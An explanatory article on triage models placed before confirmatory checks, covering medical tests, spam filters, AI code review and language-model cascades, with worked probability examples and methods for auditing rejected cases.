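# Triage models with a confirmatory check downstream: when staging contains errors and when it hides them

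## What a triage model is and why confirmation seems to make it safe

A triage model is a fast model, cheap to run, that scores, ranks or filters cases before they reach a slower and more trusted check. This confirmatory check may be a genetic test, a radiologist or another human reviewer, and it produces the result that people act on. Together they form a staged pipeline. The cases that the model does not pass on are its rejected cases.

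Doctors used this arrangement long before machine learning. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) defined a triage test as one used before an existing test, so that only patients with a particular result go on to the existing one. One of its examples is the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple decision aid for suspected ankle fractures. Patients cleared by the rules do not need an X-ray. The rules may well be less accurate than an X-ray, but doctors use them to reduce the number of X-rays, not to make the diagnosis more accurate.

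### Faces, email and code

Some rare genetic disorders give the face a characteristic look that specialists have learned to recognise. GestaltMatcher, a tool trained on images of people with confirmed genetic diagnoses, ranks possible disorders from a single portrait photo. A doctor can use the ranking when choosing a genetic test. The photo costs almost nothing, and doctors rely on the genetic test for the diagnosis.

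If the list leaves out a disorder, whether doctors can still find it depends on which DNA test they order. Gene-targeted testing covers one gene or a panel of genes, and *A framework for the evaluation of patients with congenital facial weakness* notes that the clinician must first settle on a likely diagnosis and guess which genes are involved. If the photo has led the doctor to the wrong panel, the test does not examine the responsible gene and comes back negative. Exome sequencing covers the protein-coding genes and genome sequencing covers the whole genome, so neither depends on such a guess. They have become the diagnostic standard in many countries, as Tzung-Chien Hsieh writes in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In that setting, the face score helps to sort genetic variants that the laboratory has already found, and a low-ranking gene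 stays in the data, where it can still be checked.

Gmail's spam filter works on a much larger scale. It sorts messages automatically and moves suspected spam to a separate folder. The authority is the recipient, the only person who knows whether a message was wanted. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, Gmail permanently deletes messages in that folder after 30 days. Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam* warns that the filter sometimes catches legitimate mail and recommends checking the folder. A rejected message therefore gets its confirmatory check only if the recipient looks for it within those 30 days.

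The last example comes from software. Programmers who want to change shared code submit the change as a pull request, which colleagues usually read and approve before it takes effect. GitHub, a site that hosts such code, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot that usually finishes in under 30 seconds. GitHub says that Copilot's comments do not by default count towards the approvals a pull request needs. The human who approves the change is the authority. Strictly speaking, Copilot rejects nothing, because the human can see the whole change, including the lines Copilot didn't comment on. But the human doesn't have to read those lines closely.

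### The argument for safety

People who build and use these tools make much the same argument in their defence, that the model decides nothing and so its mistakes cannot do much harm. FDNA, the company behind the face-analysis tool Face2Gene, says in a disclaimer in *Digital Front Door with AI‑Image Analysis & Risk Assessment* that the tool gives no diagnosis and that its outputs "must be validated through clinical evaluation and appropriate testing". Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes Copilot's role as "advisory" and tells programmers to rely on human review. Britain's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot does not replace human code review or security review. Researchers with nothing to sell take a similar position. The review *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) gives facial AI the job of generating hypotheses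 and rules out autonomous diagnosis.

If the confirmatory check is good, a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary check. The DNA test comes back negative, or the programmer reads a silly comment and dismisses it. The triage model also lets experts spend less time on routine work. GitHub (2025) advertised Copilot's code reviews as a way to offload basic reviews and start improving the code while waiting for a human reviewer.

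The defence is at its most persuasive where the trusted check is scarce. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled a rapid COVID-19 test in front of the laboratory PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. The rapid test was poor at finding infections. It caught only half of them, though it correctly cleared 95.9% of uninfected people. Bouttell and Hawkins assumed that 5% of the people tested were infected. For 10,000 people, their figures give these counts:

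| Rapid test result | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, goes on to PCR | 250 | 390 | 640 |
| Negative, no PCR | 250 | 9,110 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Most of the vocabulary of the subject can be read off this table:

- Prevalence is the share of true cases among all cases that reach a stage, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%.
- A miss, or false negative, is a true case that the test or pipeline fails to find. The rapid test has 250.
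- A false alarm, or false positive, is a case flagged as true that is not. There are 390.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases found: 250 of 500, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test correctly clears: 9,110 of 9,500, or 95.9%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true: 250 of 640, or 39%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that really are clear: 9,110 of 9,360, or 97%.

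Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Predictive values are the proportions of positive and negative results that are correct, so they shift with prevalence even when the test itself stays the same.

Now suppose the laboratory can run only 640 PCR tests. If it picks people without triage, it will find about 32 infections, which is 5% of 640. If it tests the 640 people with a positive rapid test, it will find 250. Even though the rapid test misses half of all infections, triage raises the number found nearly eightfold. This comparison assumes that there are enough people and rapid tests, and that infection is as common among the people whom the laboratory could not otherwise have reached. Most of the 250 infected people whom the rapid test missed would not have had a PCR test without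 triage either.

### The cases that nobody confirms

If the laboratory has enough capacity to test all 10,000 people, the conclusion about the same rapid test reverses. PCR alone would find all 500 infections, because Bouttell and Hawkins treat its result as the truth. Using the rapid test first avoids about 94% of the PCR tests but finds only 250 of the infections.

The objection to the safety argument is that a confirmatory check, however good, can correct errors only among the cases it receives. PCR corrects all 390 false alarms but none of the 250 misses, because the missed people never get a PCR test. The claim that "everything the model outputs is confirmed" may therefore be true and still leave out the people who matter most, those the model missed.

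The rejected cases can also look reassuring. In the table, 97% of the people with a negative rapid test are uninfected, yet half of all the infections are among them. Infection was rare, so even a large share of the infected people makes up only a small share of those who tested negative.

A pipeline can even look better as it misses more cases. *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?* (Sikkens, Beekman and colleagues, 2016) describes two imaginary hospitals that use a checklist and a blood test to decide which patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, get a CT scan. In the first hospital 80% of the scans are normal, and in the second only 30%. A doctor at the second hospital accuses the first of ordering too many scans, and a manager who saw only the scan results would probably agree. But if the triage procedure performs equally well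 in both places, about 0.5% of the patients sent away without a scan have a clot in the first hospital, against about 4.5% in the second, though the second estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.0% to 9.2%). The likely reason is that doctors in the second hospital start the procedure only when they already strongly suspect a clot, so more of the patients they test have one, including more of those the triage clears.

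Test evaluators therefore want a triage test to have high sensitivity and will accept fairly low specificity. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, suggest that a useful triage test might have a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of only 0.30. It would miss one in a thousand people with the disease and spare 30% of those without it any further testing, but the other 70% would still need the confirmatory test. Bouttell and Hawkins also ran their model with the rapid test's sensitivity and specificity swapped, so that it caught 95.9% of infections and cleared only half of the uninfected. For 10,000 people, missed infections fell from 250 to about 20, and the number of PCR tests rose from 640 to about 5,230.

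### Ranking, shortlisting and removing

A defender can reply that many triage models reject nobody. This is true of some of them, depending on what people do with the output.

Ranking changes the order in which experts check cases, but they still check all of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines a class of software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. Such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case. Even so, the FDA lists a risk that alerts about some patients will delay the reading of other patients' scans. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this effect. The average wait for a report on a collapsed lung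 fell from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest wait rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes because cases the AI missed moved towards the bottom of the list. A cap on waiting time reduced the longest wait to 979 minutes. Some patients whose cases the AI missed waited dangerously long, but a radiologist still read their X-rays because the simulated department cleared its whole list once every 24 hours.

Shortlisting offers a fixed number of candidates. Developers often measure it by "top-10 accuracy", which GestaltMatcher explains as the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first ten suggestions. The figure holds only for a doctor who considers all ten. GeneDx's *From thousands of variants to one answer* reports that the company's software ranks 98% of diagnostic gene variants among the top three candidates, so an analyst who always stopped at three would miss one diagnostic variant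 in fifty. Reading further down does not help if the answer is missing from the list. Face2Gene's original algorithm chooses among 300 syndromes, according to *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool* (2025), so a patient with any other disorder gets only wrong suggestions from it. FDNA has since added a second algorithm that can match disorders outside that set.

When a case is removed, nobody checks it. The ankle rules remove cases explicitly, and people who evaluate such rules know they must look for missed fractures.

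A tool that ranks cases can start removing them without any change to its code. Suppose software sorts 500 scans by urgency. If radiologists read all 500, the software has only ranked them. If they read 200 on a busy day and nobody returns to the rest, it has in effect removed 300 scans, though its manual still describes it as a ranking tool and its output looks the same as the day before. Gmail's spam folder works in a similar way. It serves as a low-priority inbox for someone who checks it every week, but Gmail deletes the messages after 30 days, so someone who never opens the folder never sees them.

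Sometimes the maker adds the new role on purpose. Face2Gene's best-known function ranks syndromes for a patient a doctor is already investigating. Its newer Pediatrician View estimates how unusual a child's face is, which FDNA says may support the decision to refer the child for genetic study. An error in the ranking may send a doctor to the wrong gene, but an error in the estimate may mean that the child never sees a geneticist. The child then gets no DNA test that could correct the error, so the disclaimer about appropriate testing doesn't help.

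Copilot has moved in the same direction. An earlier help page, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, said that Copilot "always" leaves a comment and never an approval. The current page says "by default". In September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators authorise Copilot to give approvals that count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. But in a repository that requires only one approval, Copilot, which used to point out possible bugs for a human reviewer, could clear a change that no human has read.

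### Which error loses the case

The words "positive" and "negative" confuse people when they compare pipelines. In medicine a positive result usually means disease, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary test and a false negative to a missed patient. A spam filter's positives are the messages it throws out, so a false positive is a wanted email that never arrives and a false negative is an advertisement that takes a second to delete. A low false positive rate therefore means few unnecessary tests in medicine but few lost emails in spam filtering.

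The meaning of "positive" can flip within one product. When Copilot comments on a line of code, the positive is a suspected bug, so a false positive wastes a programmer's time. When it approves a pull request, the natural choice is to call the approval the positive, so a false positive lets a bug reach users.

It is safer to define a miss as the loss of a case that must be kept, such as a patient with the disorder, a bug, or a wanted email. By this definition, a filter that sends a job offer to the spam folder has missed it, even though an engineer would log the error as a false positive.

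## What probability theory says about two checks in a row

In the COVID-19 example, Bouttell and Hawkins treated the PCR result as the truth, so only the rapid test could be wrong. Most confirmatory checks can be wrong too. A radiologist may overlook a tumour, and a programmer may approve a change with a bug in it. When both stages can be wrong, the pipeline's accuracy depends on how often each is wrong and whether they are wrong on the same cases.

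### The serial rule

Most staged pipelines follow what statisticians call the serial rule, or AND rule, under which a case counts as positive only if it tests positive at both stages.

Call the triage model's sensitivity and specificity Se1 and Sp1, and those of the confirmatory check Se2 and Sp2. A true case passes triage with probability Se1, and the check then confirms it with probability Se2. The sensitivity of the whole pipeline is therefore

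Se = Se1 × Se2

A harmless case, meaning one without the condition, becomes a false alarm only if both stages wrongly flag it. The triage model does this with probability 1 − Sp1 and the check with probability 1 − Sp2, so the pipeline's specificity is

Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true status, an error by one stage does not change the probability that the other will err.

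Suppose that 10,000 cases arrive and 100 of them are true. The triage model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the check has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. On average, the cases then divide as follows:

| | True cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected by the triage model | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 |
| Passed to the check | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 |
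| Confirmed by the check | 85.5 | 19.8 | 105.3 |

If the check examined all 10,000 cases, it would find 95 true cases and raise 99 false alarms. Triage avoids 7,930 checks and about 79 false alarms, but it misses 9.5 true cases that the check would have found. Triage also makes the positive results look better, because 81% of them are true, compared with 49% without it.

The pipeline misses 14.5 true cases. The triage model misses ten, and the check misses the other 4.5. Even with a perfect check, the pipeline would find only 90 true cases. With the current check and a triage sensitivity of 0.99, it would find about 94.

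Swapping the two stages leaves both formulas unchanged. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, point out that the order of the tests changes the cost but not the accuracy. If the expensive check went first and the triage model then examined its 194 positives, the pipeline would still find 85.5 true cases and raise 19.8 false alarms, but it would need 10,000 expensive checks instead of 2,070. A true case is lost if either stage misses it, and the triage model misses more of them here only because it is less sensitive.

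A pipeline could instead count a case as positive if either stage flags it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this the OR rule, or "believe the positive", in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. It would find 99.5 of the 100 true cases, but it would raise about 2,059 false alarms, and the check would have to examine the 7,930 cases that the triage model cleared. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the AND rule, which requires both stages to flag a case, cannot raise sensitivity above that of a single test.

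### When both stages err on the same cases

Researchers often assume conditional independence because it keeps the mathematics simple and because test manufacturers rarely report how one test's results relate to another's, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. But a faint tumour may be hard for both the software and the radiologist to see. Other tests, such as PCR and antibody tests for coronavirus, tend to miss different people, because antibodies can take weeks to develop after infection and by then a PCR test is likely to be negative.

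To allow for this, statisticians add a covariance to each formula, one for the true cases and one for the harmless ones:

Se = Se1 × Se2 + cov(true)

Sp = 1 − [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + cov(harmless)]

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses these equations to combine a blood test and a faecal test for paratuberculosis (a bowel disease) in sheep. The first covariance is positive if the two stages tend to find and miss the same true cases, and the second is positive if they tend to flag the same harmless ones.

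Both covariances have limits. At most 90 of the 100 true cases can test positive at both stages, because the triage model finds only 90. At least 85 must test positive at both, because the triage model misses ten and the check would miss five, which makes at most 15 different cases. The pipeline's sensitivity is therefore between 0.85 and 0.90, and the covariance among true cases is between −0.005 and 0.045. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general upper limit as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product.

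The same counting works for the harmless cases. The triage model flags 1,980 of them and the check would flag 99, so the number that both flag can be anything from 0 to 99.

| How the errors overlap | True cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 85 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 85.5 | 19.8 |
| As much as possible | 90 | 99 |
| No triage, every case checked | 95 | 99 |

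The independence assumption hardly affects the sensitivity, which cannot exceed the triage model's 0.90 whatever the overlap, but it greatly affects the number of false alarms. If all 99 harmless cases that would mislead the check are also among the 1,980 that the triage model flags, triage filters out none of them. The check still clears the other 1,881, but the pipeline raises as many false alarms as checking everything would, and its only advantage is that it needs fewer checks. This worst case requires a correlation of only about 0.20 between the two stages' results on harmless cases, which is the maximum possible with these specificities. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) reached the same general result for tests on pigs and cattle in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. If two tests tend to agree on healthy animals, using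 them in series gives a lower specificity than independence predicts.

A less obvious effect of shared misses is that triage loses fewer true cases that the check would have caught. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the check would have missed five of the ten rejected true cases anyway, so triage loses five extra cases instead of 9.5. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the mechanism, in which positive dependence raises the second test's sensitivity among people who tested positive the first time and lowers it among those who tested negative. In the example, the check's sensitivity would be 100% among the true cases that pass triage and 50% among the rejected ones.

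Data from Fanshawe and colleagues show how large the overlap can be. Patients with bowel symptoms twice took a faecal immunochemical test, which detects traces of blood in the stool. Of the 1,299 patients without colorectal cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A serial rule would have had a specificity of 95%, rather than the 99% expected under independence. This is close to a worst case, because both stages were the same test, and someone who bleeds for a harmless reason may well do so again. Only ten patients in the data had cancer, too few to say much about shared misses.

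AI models that check each other's work also share errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability and writes no text, with a frontier language model at judging whether source documents support a claim. They were both wrong on the same 66 of 495 claims, about three times the 21.6 expected if their errors were independent. This count mixes supported and unsupported claims, so it measures the overlap less cleanly than the two covariances do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev and several language models graded work against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. A more accurate checker may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models,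 and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

A face photo and a DNA test examine different evidence, so their errors should be less correlated than those of two language models trained on similar text.

### When it pays to reject a case

Rejecting a case saves the cost of a check but may lose a true case. Let p be the probability that a particular case is true, given what the triage model found. Sending the case on costs one check, C. With probability p × Se2 the case is true and the check finds it, which avoids the cost of a miss, M. Sending the case on is therefore worthwhile if p × Se2 × M is greater than C, or

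p > C / (Se2 × M)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this kind of limit to medicine as the "testing threshold" in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The testing threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between ruling the disease out and ordering a test, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Böttcher and Felder trace the underlying calculation to 1884, when Charles Sanders Peirce used it to work out the value of tornado forecasts.

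Suppose that one miss is as bad as 1,000 checks. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the threshold is 1 / 950, or about 0.00105. The 7,930 rejected cases in the example include ten true ones, an average of 0.00126. That is above the threshold, so the triage model should not have rejected them as a group. Checking them all would take 7,930 checks and recover 9.5 true cases on average, which is worth 9,500 checks. If a miss were equivalent to fewer than about 835 checks, rejecting the whole group would be better.

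An average probability can hide differences among the rejected cases. If one half of them contained eight of the true cases and the other half contained two, a case in the first half would have a probability of about 0.002 of being true, and a case in the second about 0.0005. The pipeline should then check the first half and keep rejecting the second. This requires a triage model that reports a score rather than only a yes or a no.

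The simple formula also ignores the cost of false alarms. Böttcher and Felder include it. If a false alarm costs A, their threshold becomes

p > [C + (1 − Sp2) × A] / [Se2 × M + (1 − Sp2) × A]

Checking the rejected cases would add about 79 false alarms. If each one cost as much as 20 checks, for example because it led to an unnecessary biopsy, the false alarms would cancel the gain.

Shared errors can also reverse the answer. The relevant Se2 is the check's sensitivity among the rejected cases, which falls to 0.50 if the errors overlap as much as possible. The threshold then rises to 0.002. Checking all the rejected cases would recover only five true ones, which are together worth 5,000 checks. That is fewer checks than the work would take, so rejecting the cases without a check would be the right decision. Both the overlap and the number of true cases among the rejected ones are hard to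 know because nobody normally checks those cases.

### Losses over many stages

Some pipelines have many more than two stages. A well-known early example is the face detector that Viola and Jones (2001) describe in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. They built it to run on the slow computers of the time. It moved a small window across an image and decided at each position whether the window contained a face. Faces were rare, with 507 in the 75 million windows of one test set.

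Viola and Jones arranged 38 classifiers in a row, each usually more complex than the one before, and their detector dropped a window as soon as any classifier rejected it. The first classifier made only two brightness comparisons, such as whether the eye region was darker than the cheeks below it. They set its threshold low enough to keep every face in their validation images, but it also kept 40% of the windows without a face. The full detector had over 6,000 such comparisons but computed an average of only ten per window.

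In a longer account of the detector, Viola and Jones consider a cascade of ten stages. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps 0.99^10, or about 90%. If each stage also keeps 30% of the other windows, 0.30^10 of them survive, or about six in a million. A stage can therefore let through many false alarms, because later stages will remove most of them, but it must miss very few faces. With 38 stages that each kept 99% of faces, the cascade would lose nearly a third of them. To keep 90%, each stage could lose only about 0.3% of the faces it received. Learning algorithms usually aim for few errors overall. Viola and Jones note in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that these algorithms do not typically address the problem of reaching extremely high detection rates.

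These products do not require independence, because Viola and Jones defined each stage's rate on the windows that reach it. Testing each stage separately on ordinary images therefore would not give these rates. Windows that have passed several stages are harder to tell from faces, so a later classifier has a higher false alarm rate for the same detection rate. Viola and Jones therefore trained each new stage on false alarms from the stages before it. They had no similar remedy for faces that a stage had rejected.

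Adding stages also removes fewer false alarms than multiplying their error rates suggests if the stages tend to make the same mistakes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analysed systems that return a language model's answer only if a series of AI checks all accept it. Suppose each check accepts 30% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of passing each check, two checks let through 9%. If instead 30% of the wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, any number of checks lets through 30%.

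Han worked out a case between these extremes, in which half of the answers are wrong at first and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong after five checks and 0.0006% after ten. With the correlation, the figures are 4.7% and 1.8%. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that such checks accept. If 5% of the wrong answers get past every check of this kind, at least 4.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong however many checks the system runs. Han recommends using a different kind of model or a different source of evidence instead of adding more checks. The percentages come from a mathematical model, tested on simulated data, that assumes the checks never reject a correct answer.

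When Han drops that last assumption, extra checks can do harm. In one example, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But few of the correct answers pass reliably, and after enough checks nearly all the accepted answers are wrong. Han measures only the quality of the accepted answers, because the systems can generate another answer if a check rejects a correct one. That reasoning does not apply to a hospital, where accepting another patient does not make up for wrongly sending one home.

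### When confidence is a good reason to pass a case on

Language-model cascades use triage slightly differently. A cheap model answers every question, and the system passes a question to a more expensive model if the cheap one's confidence is low. Engineers call this deferral. The questions that the cheap model answers confidently are equivalent to rejected cases because they never reach the second model, so a confident mistake goes straight to the user.

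Low confidence seems an obvious reason to ask for a second opinion, but it measures only half of what matters. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is to defer if

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of using the second model, in the same units as accuracy. Suppose the cheap model has a 60% chance of being right on one question and a 40% chance on another, and the expensive model has chances of 95% and 45%. Confidence alone would send the second question on first, for a gain of five percentage points. The first question would gain 35.

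Confidence is sufficient if it ranks the questions in the same order as this difference. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every question. The cost threshold for rejecting a case rests on the same assumption, because it uses a single value of Se2 for all cases.

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe situations in which the first model's confidence is a poor guide to which questions to defer. The second model may be a specialist that does well on some kinds of question and little better than chance on others, so the system defers questions that the cheap model would have answered better. A gene panel is a specialist in this sense because it covers only some genes. If the recorded answers are unreliable, low confidence may mark questions on which neither model can do better than chance, and deferring them wastes money. Confidence can also mislead when the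 questions in use differ from those in training.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a confidence score improves on deferring the same number of questions at random. For two models, the average gain over all deferral rates is

a1 × (1 − a1) × (AUC1 − ½) − a2 × (1 − a2) × (AUC2 − ½)

Here a1 and a2 are the shares of questions that the cheap and the expensive model get right. AUC1 is the probability that the score is higher for a random question the cheap model got right than for one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 means the score is useless, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. AUC2 is the same measure for the expensive model's answers, still using the cheap model's score. Suppose the cheap model gets 70% of questions right, the expensive model gets 85% right, and AUC1 is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the expensive model's errors, the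 gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the score predicts the expensive model's errors as well as the cheap model's, so that AUC2 is also 0.8, the gain falls to about 2.5 points. This is because, when the score only detects hard questions, the expensive model also gets many of the questions passed to it wrong.

In Bouchard's experiments with eight language models and five benchmarks, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models did not improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the gain in the others was at most 0.43 points. Bouchard then simulated scores with an AUC1 of 0.9, better than any of the real scores. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the score reflected only the current model's errors, but the benefit disappeared when the score mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the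 models. On a set of mathematics problems, using such a score to decide when to defer was worse than deferring at random.

The more direct approach is to train a score to predict the gain from deferring. Bouchard tried this, using a numerical representation of each question and answer as input. On four of the five benchmarks, two-model cascades with this score did 1.3 to 2.7 points better than those with a score trained to predict whether the cheap model was right.

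Some confidence scores contain almost no information. For the models in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a common measure of uncertainty was near zero for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found large differences between model families in grading students' work. A small Claude model passed only 7% of its decisions to the large model, and the cascade stayed close to the large model's quality. The Gemini cascade could not close the gap with its large model because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

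The second opinion may also be no better than the first. In the comparison with Jev, the frontier model cost 187 times as much and corrected 34 of Jev's errors, but got 41 claims wrong that Jev had judged correctly. *EpiArb* (2026) cites similar results from machine translation, where stronger models are not better on every item. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that began with the most accurate of three AI judges. For some kinds of error, accuracy was highest when that judge deferred the 20% to 30% of decisions it was least confident about. For one kind, any deferral made the results worse.

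### A checker that behaves the same

All the two-stage calculations above assume that the confirmatory check has the same sensitivity and specificity whether or not a triage model came first. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states this assumption explicitly for its own model, in which the chance of a positive result on one test does not depend on the result of the other.

This is usually reasonable for a laboratory machine, which has no access to the earlier result, but a human reviewer often knows it. Triage also changes the reviewer's work. The reviewer now reads 2,070 cases instead of 10,000, and one in 23 is true instead of one in 100. The reviewer might concentrate better on the smaller number of cases, or might trust the triage model and look less carefully.

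A change of this kind can push the pipeline's results outside the limits given earlier. If reviewers found only 80% of the true cases that reached them, the pipeline would find 72, well below the supposed minimum of 85. If their specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.95 because they tended to agree with the triage model's flags, they would raise 99 false alarms, as many as if they had checked every case at their usual specificity. The upper limit of 0.90 on sensitivity still holds. Only experiments on reviewers can show whether they become more or less careful.

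## Why a pipeline cannot count its own misses, and what sampling the rejected cases shows

In the previous section's example, 100 of 10,000 cases were true, and the triage model rejected ten of those 100. Someone running a real pipeline would know neither the 100 nor the ten. Assuming for now that the confirmatory check is always right, the records would show 2,070 cases passed to the check and 90 confirmed as true. Only cases the model passes reach the check, so the model's apparent sensitivity is 90 out of 90, or 100%. It would still be 100% if the model had passed only four true cases.

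In some fields, people discover the misses later. Cancer screening programmes, for example, count the cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There is no such record when a filter rejects a wanted email and nobody looks for it.

### Verification bias

Evaluators of medical tests often have slightly better records, because some patients with a negative result get the confirmatory test anyway. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

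Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer (58% specificity). Both figures are misleading because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans did. This error is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when mostly positive cases get the confirmatory test, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low. Researchers often cannot avoid the imbalance because a reference test may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on prostate screening, points out.

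Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. For each scan result, it applies the cancer rate among people who had a biopsy to everyone with that result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so an estimated 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have it. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so an estimated 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%.

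The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the decision to biopsy is unrelated to whether they have cancer. It can adjust for recorded characteristics such as age, but not for unrecorded reasons for the biopsy. If doctors chose to biopsy the 40 people with normal scans because they could feel a lump, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overestimate the number of misses.

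The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found four cancers instead of five, it would be 62.5% instead of 57%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* supports the conclusion in its title with simulations. A good triage model produces few false negatives, so the correction is least reliable for the best models.

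Another option is to use a weaker reference test for negative cases. In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positives than for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

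### Checking a random tenth of the rejects

Choosing at random which rejected cases to check makes Begg and Greenes's assumption true by design. In the 10,000-case example, an auditor could send a random tenth of the 7,930 rejects to the check. On average, those 793 cases would include one true case. Each sampled case represents ten rejects, so the auditor multiplies the sample's counts by ten before calculating the triage model's accuracy.

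| Records used | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed cases only | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 1,980 (0%) |
| All checked cases, without weights | 90 of 91 (99%) | 792 of 2,772 (29%) |
| All checked cases, with the sampled rejects multiplied by ten | 90 of 100 (90%) | 7,920 of 9,900 (80%) |

The last row recovers the true values, but a single audit may not. The sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten missed cases, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100%. If it contains two, the estimate is 82%. Even if it contains exactly one, the total number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 56, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 62% to nearly 100%.

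The audit also needs a check that almost never flags a harmless case. With the specificity of 0.99 used earlier, the check would wrongly flag about eight of the 792 harmless cases in the sample. Multiplied by ten, these would look like 79 extra misses and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 54%. An auditor should therefore re-examine every positive in the sample, preferably with a different kind of evidence.

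The check's own misses matter less if they are equally common among passed and rejected cases. If the check finds 95% of the true cases in each group, the estimate is 85.5 out of 95, which is still 90%. But if the check tends to miss the same cases as the triage model, the estimate is too high. In the worst case from the previous section, the check finds all 90 of the passed true cases but only five of the ten rejected ones, so the estimate rises to about 95%.

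### How many checks an audit needs

Elusion is the share of true cases among the rejected ones. In the example, it is 10 out of 7,930, or 0.13%. If elusion is e, the chance that n randomly chosen rejects include no true cases is about (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. An auditor who checks n random rejects and finds no true case can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

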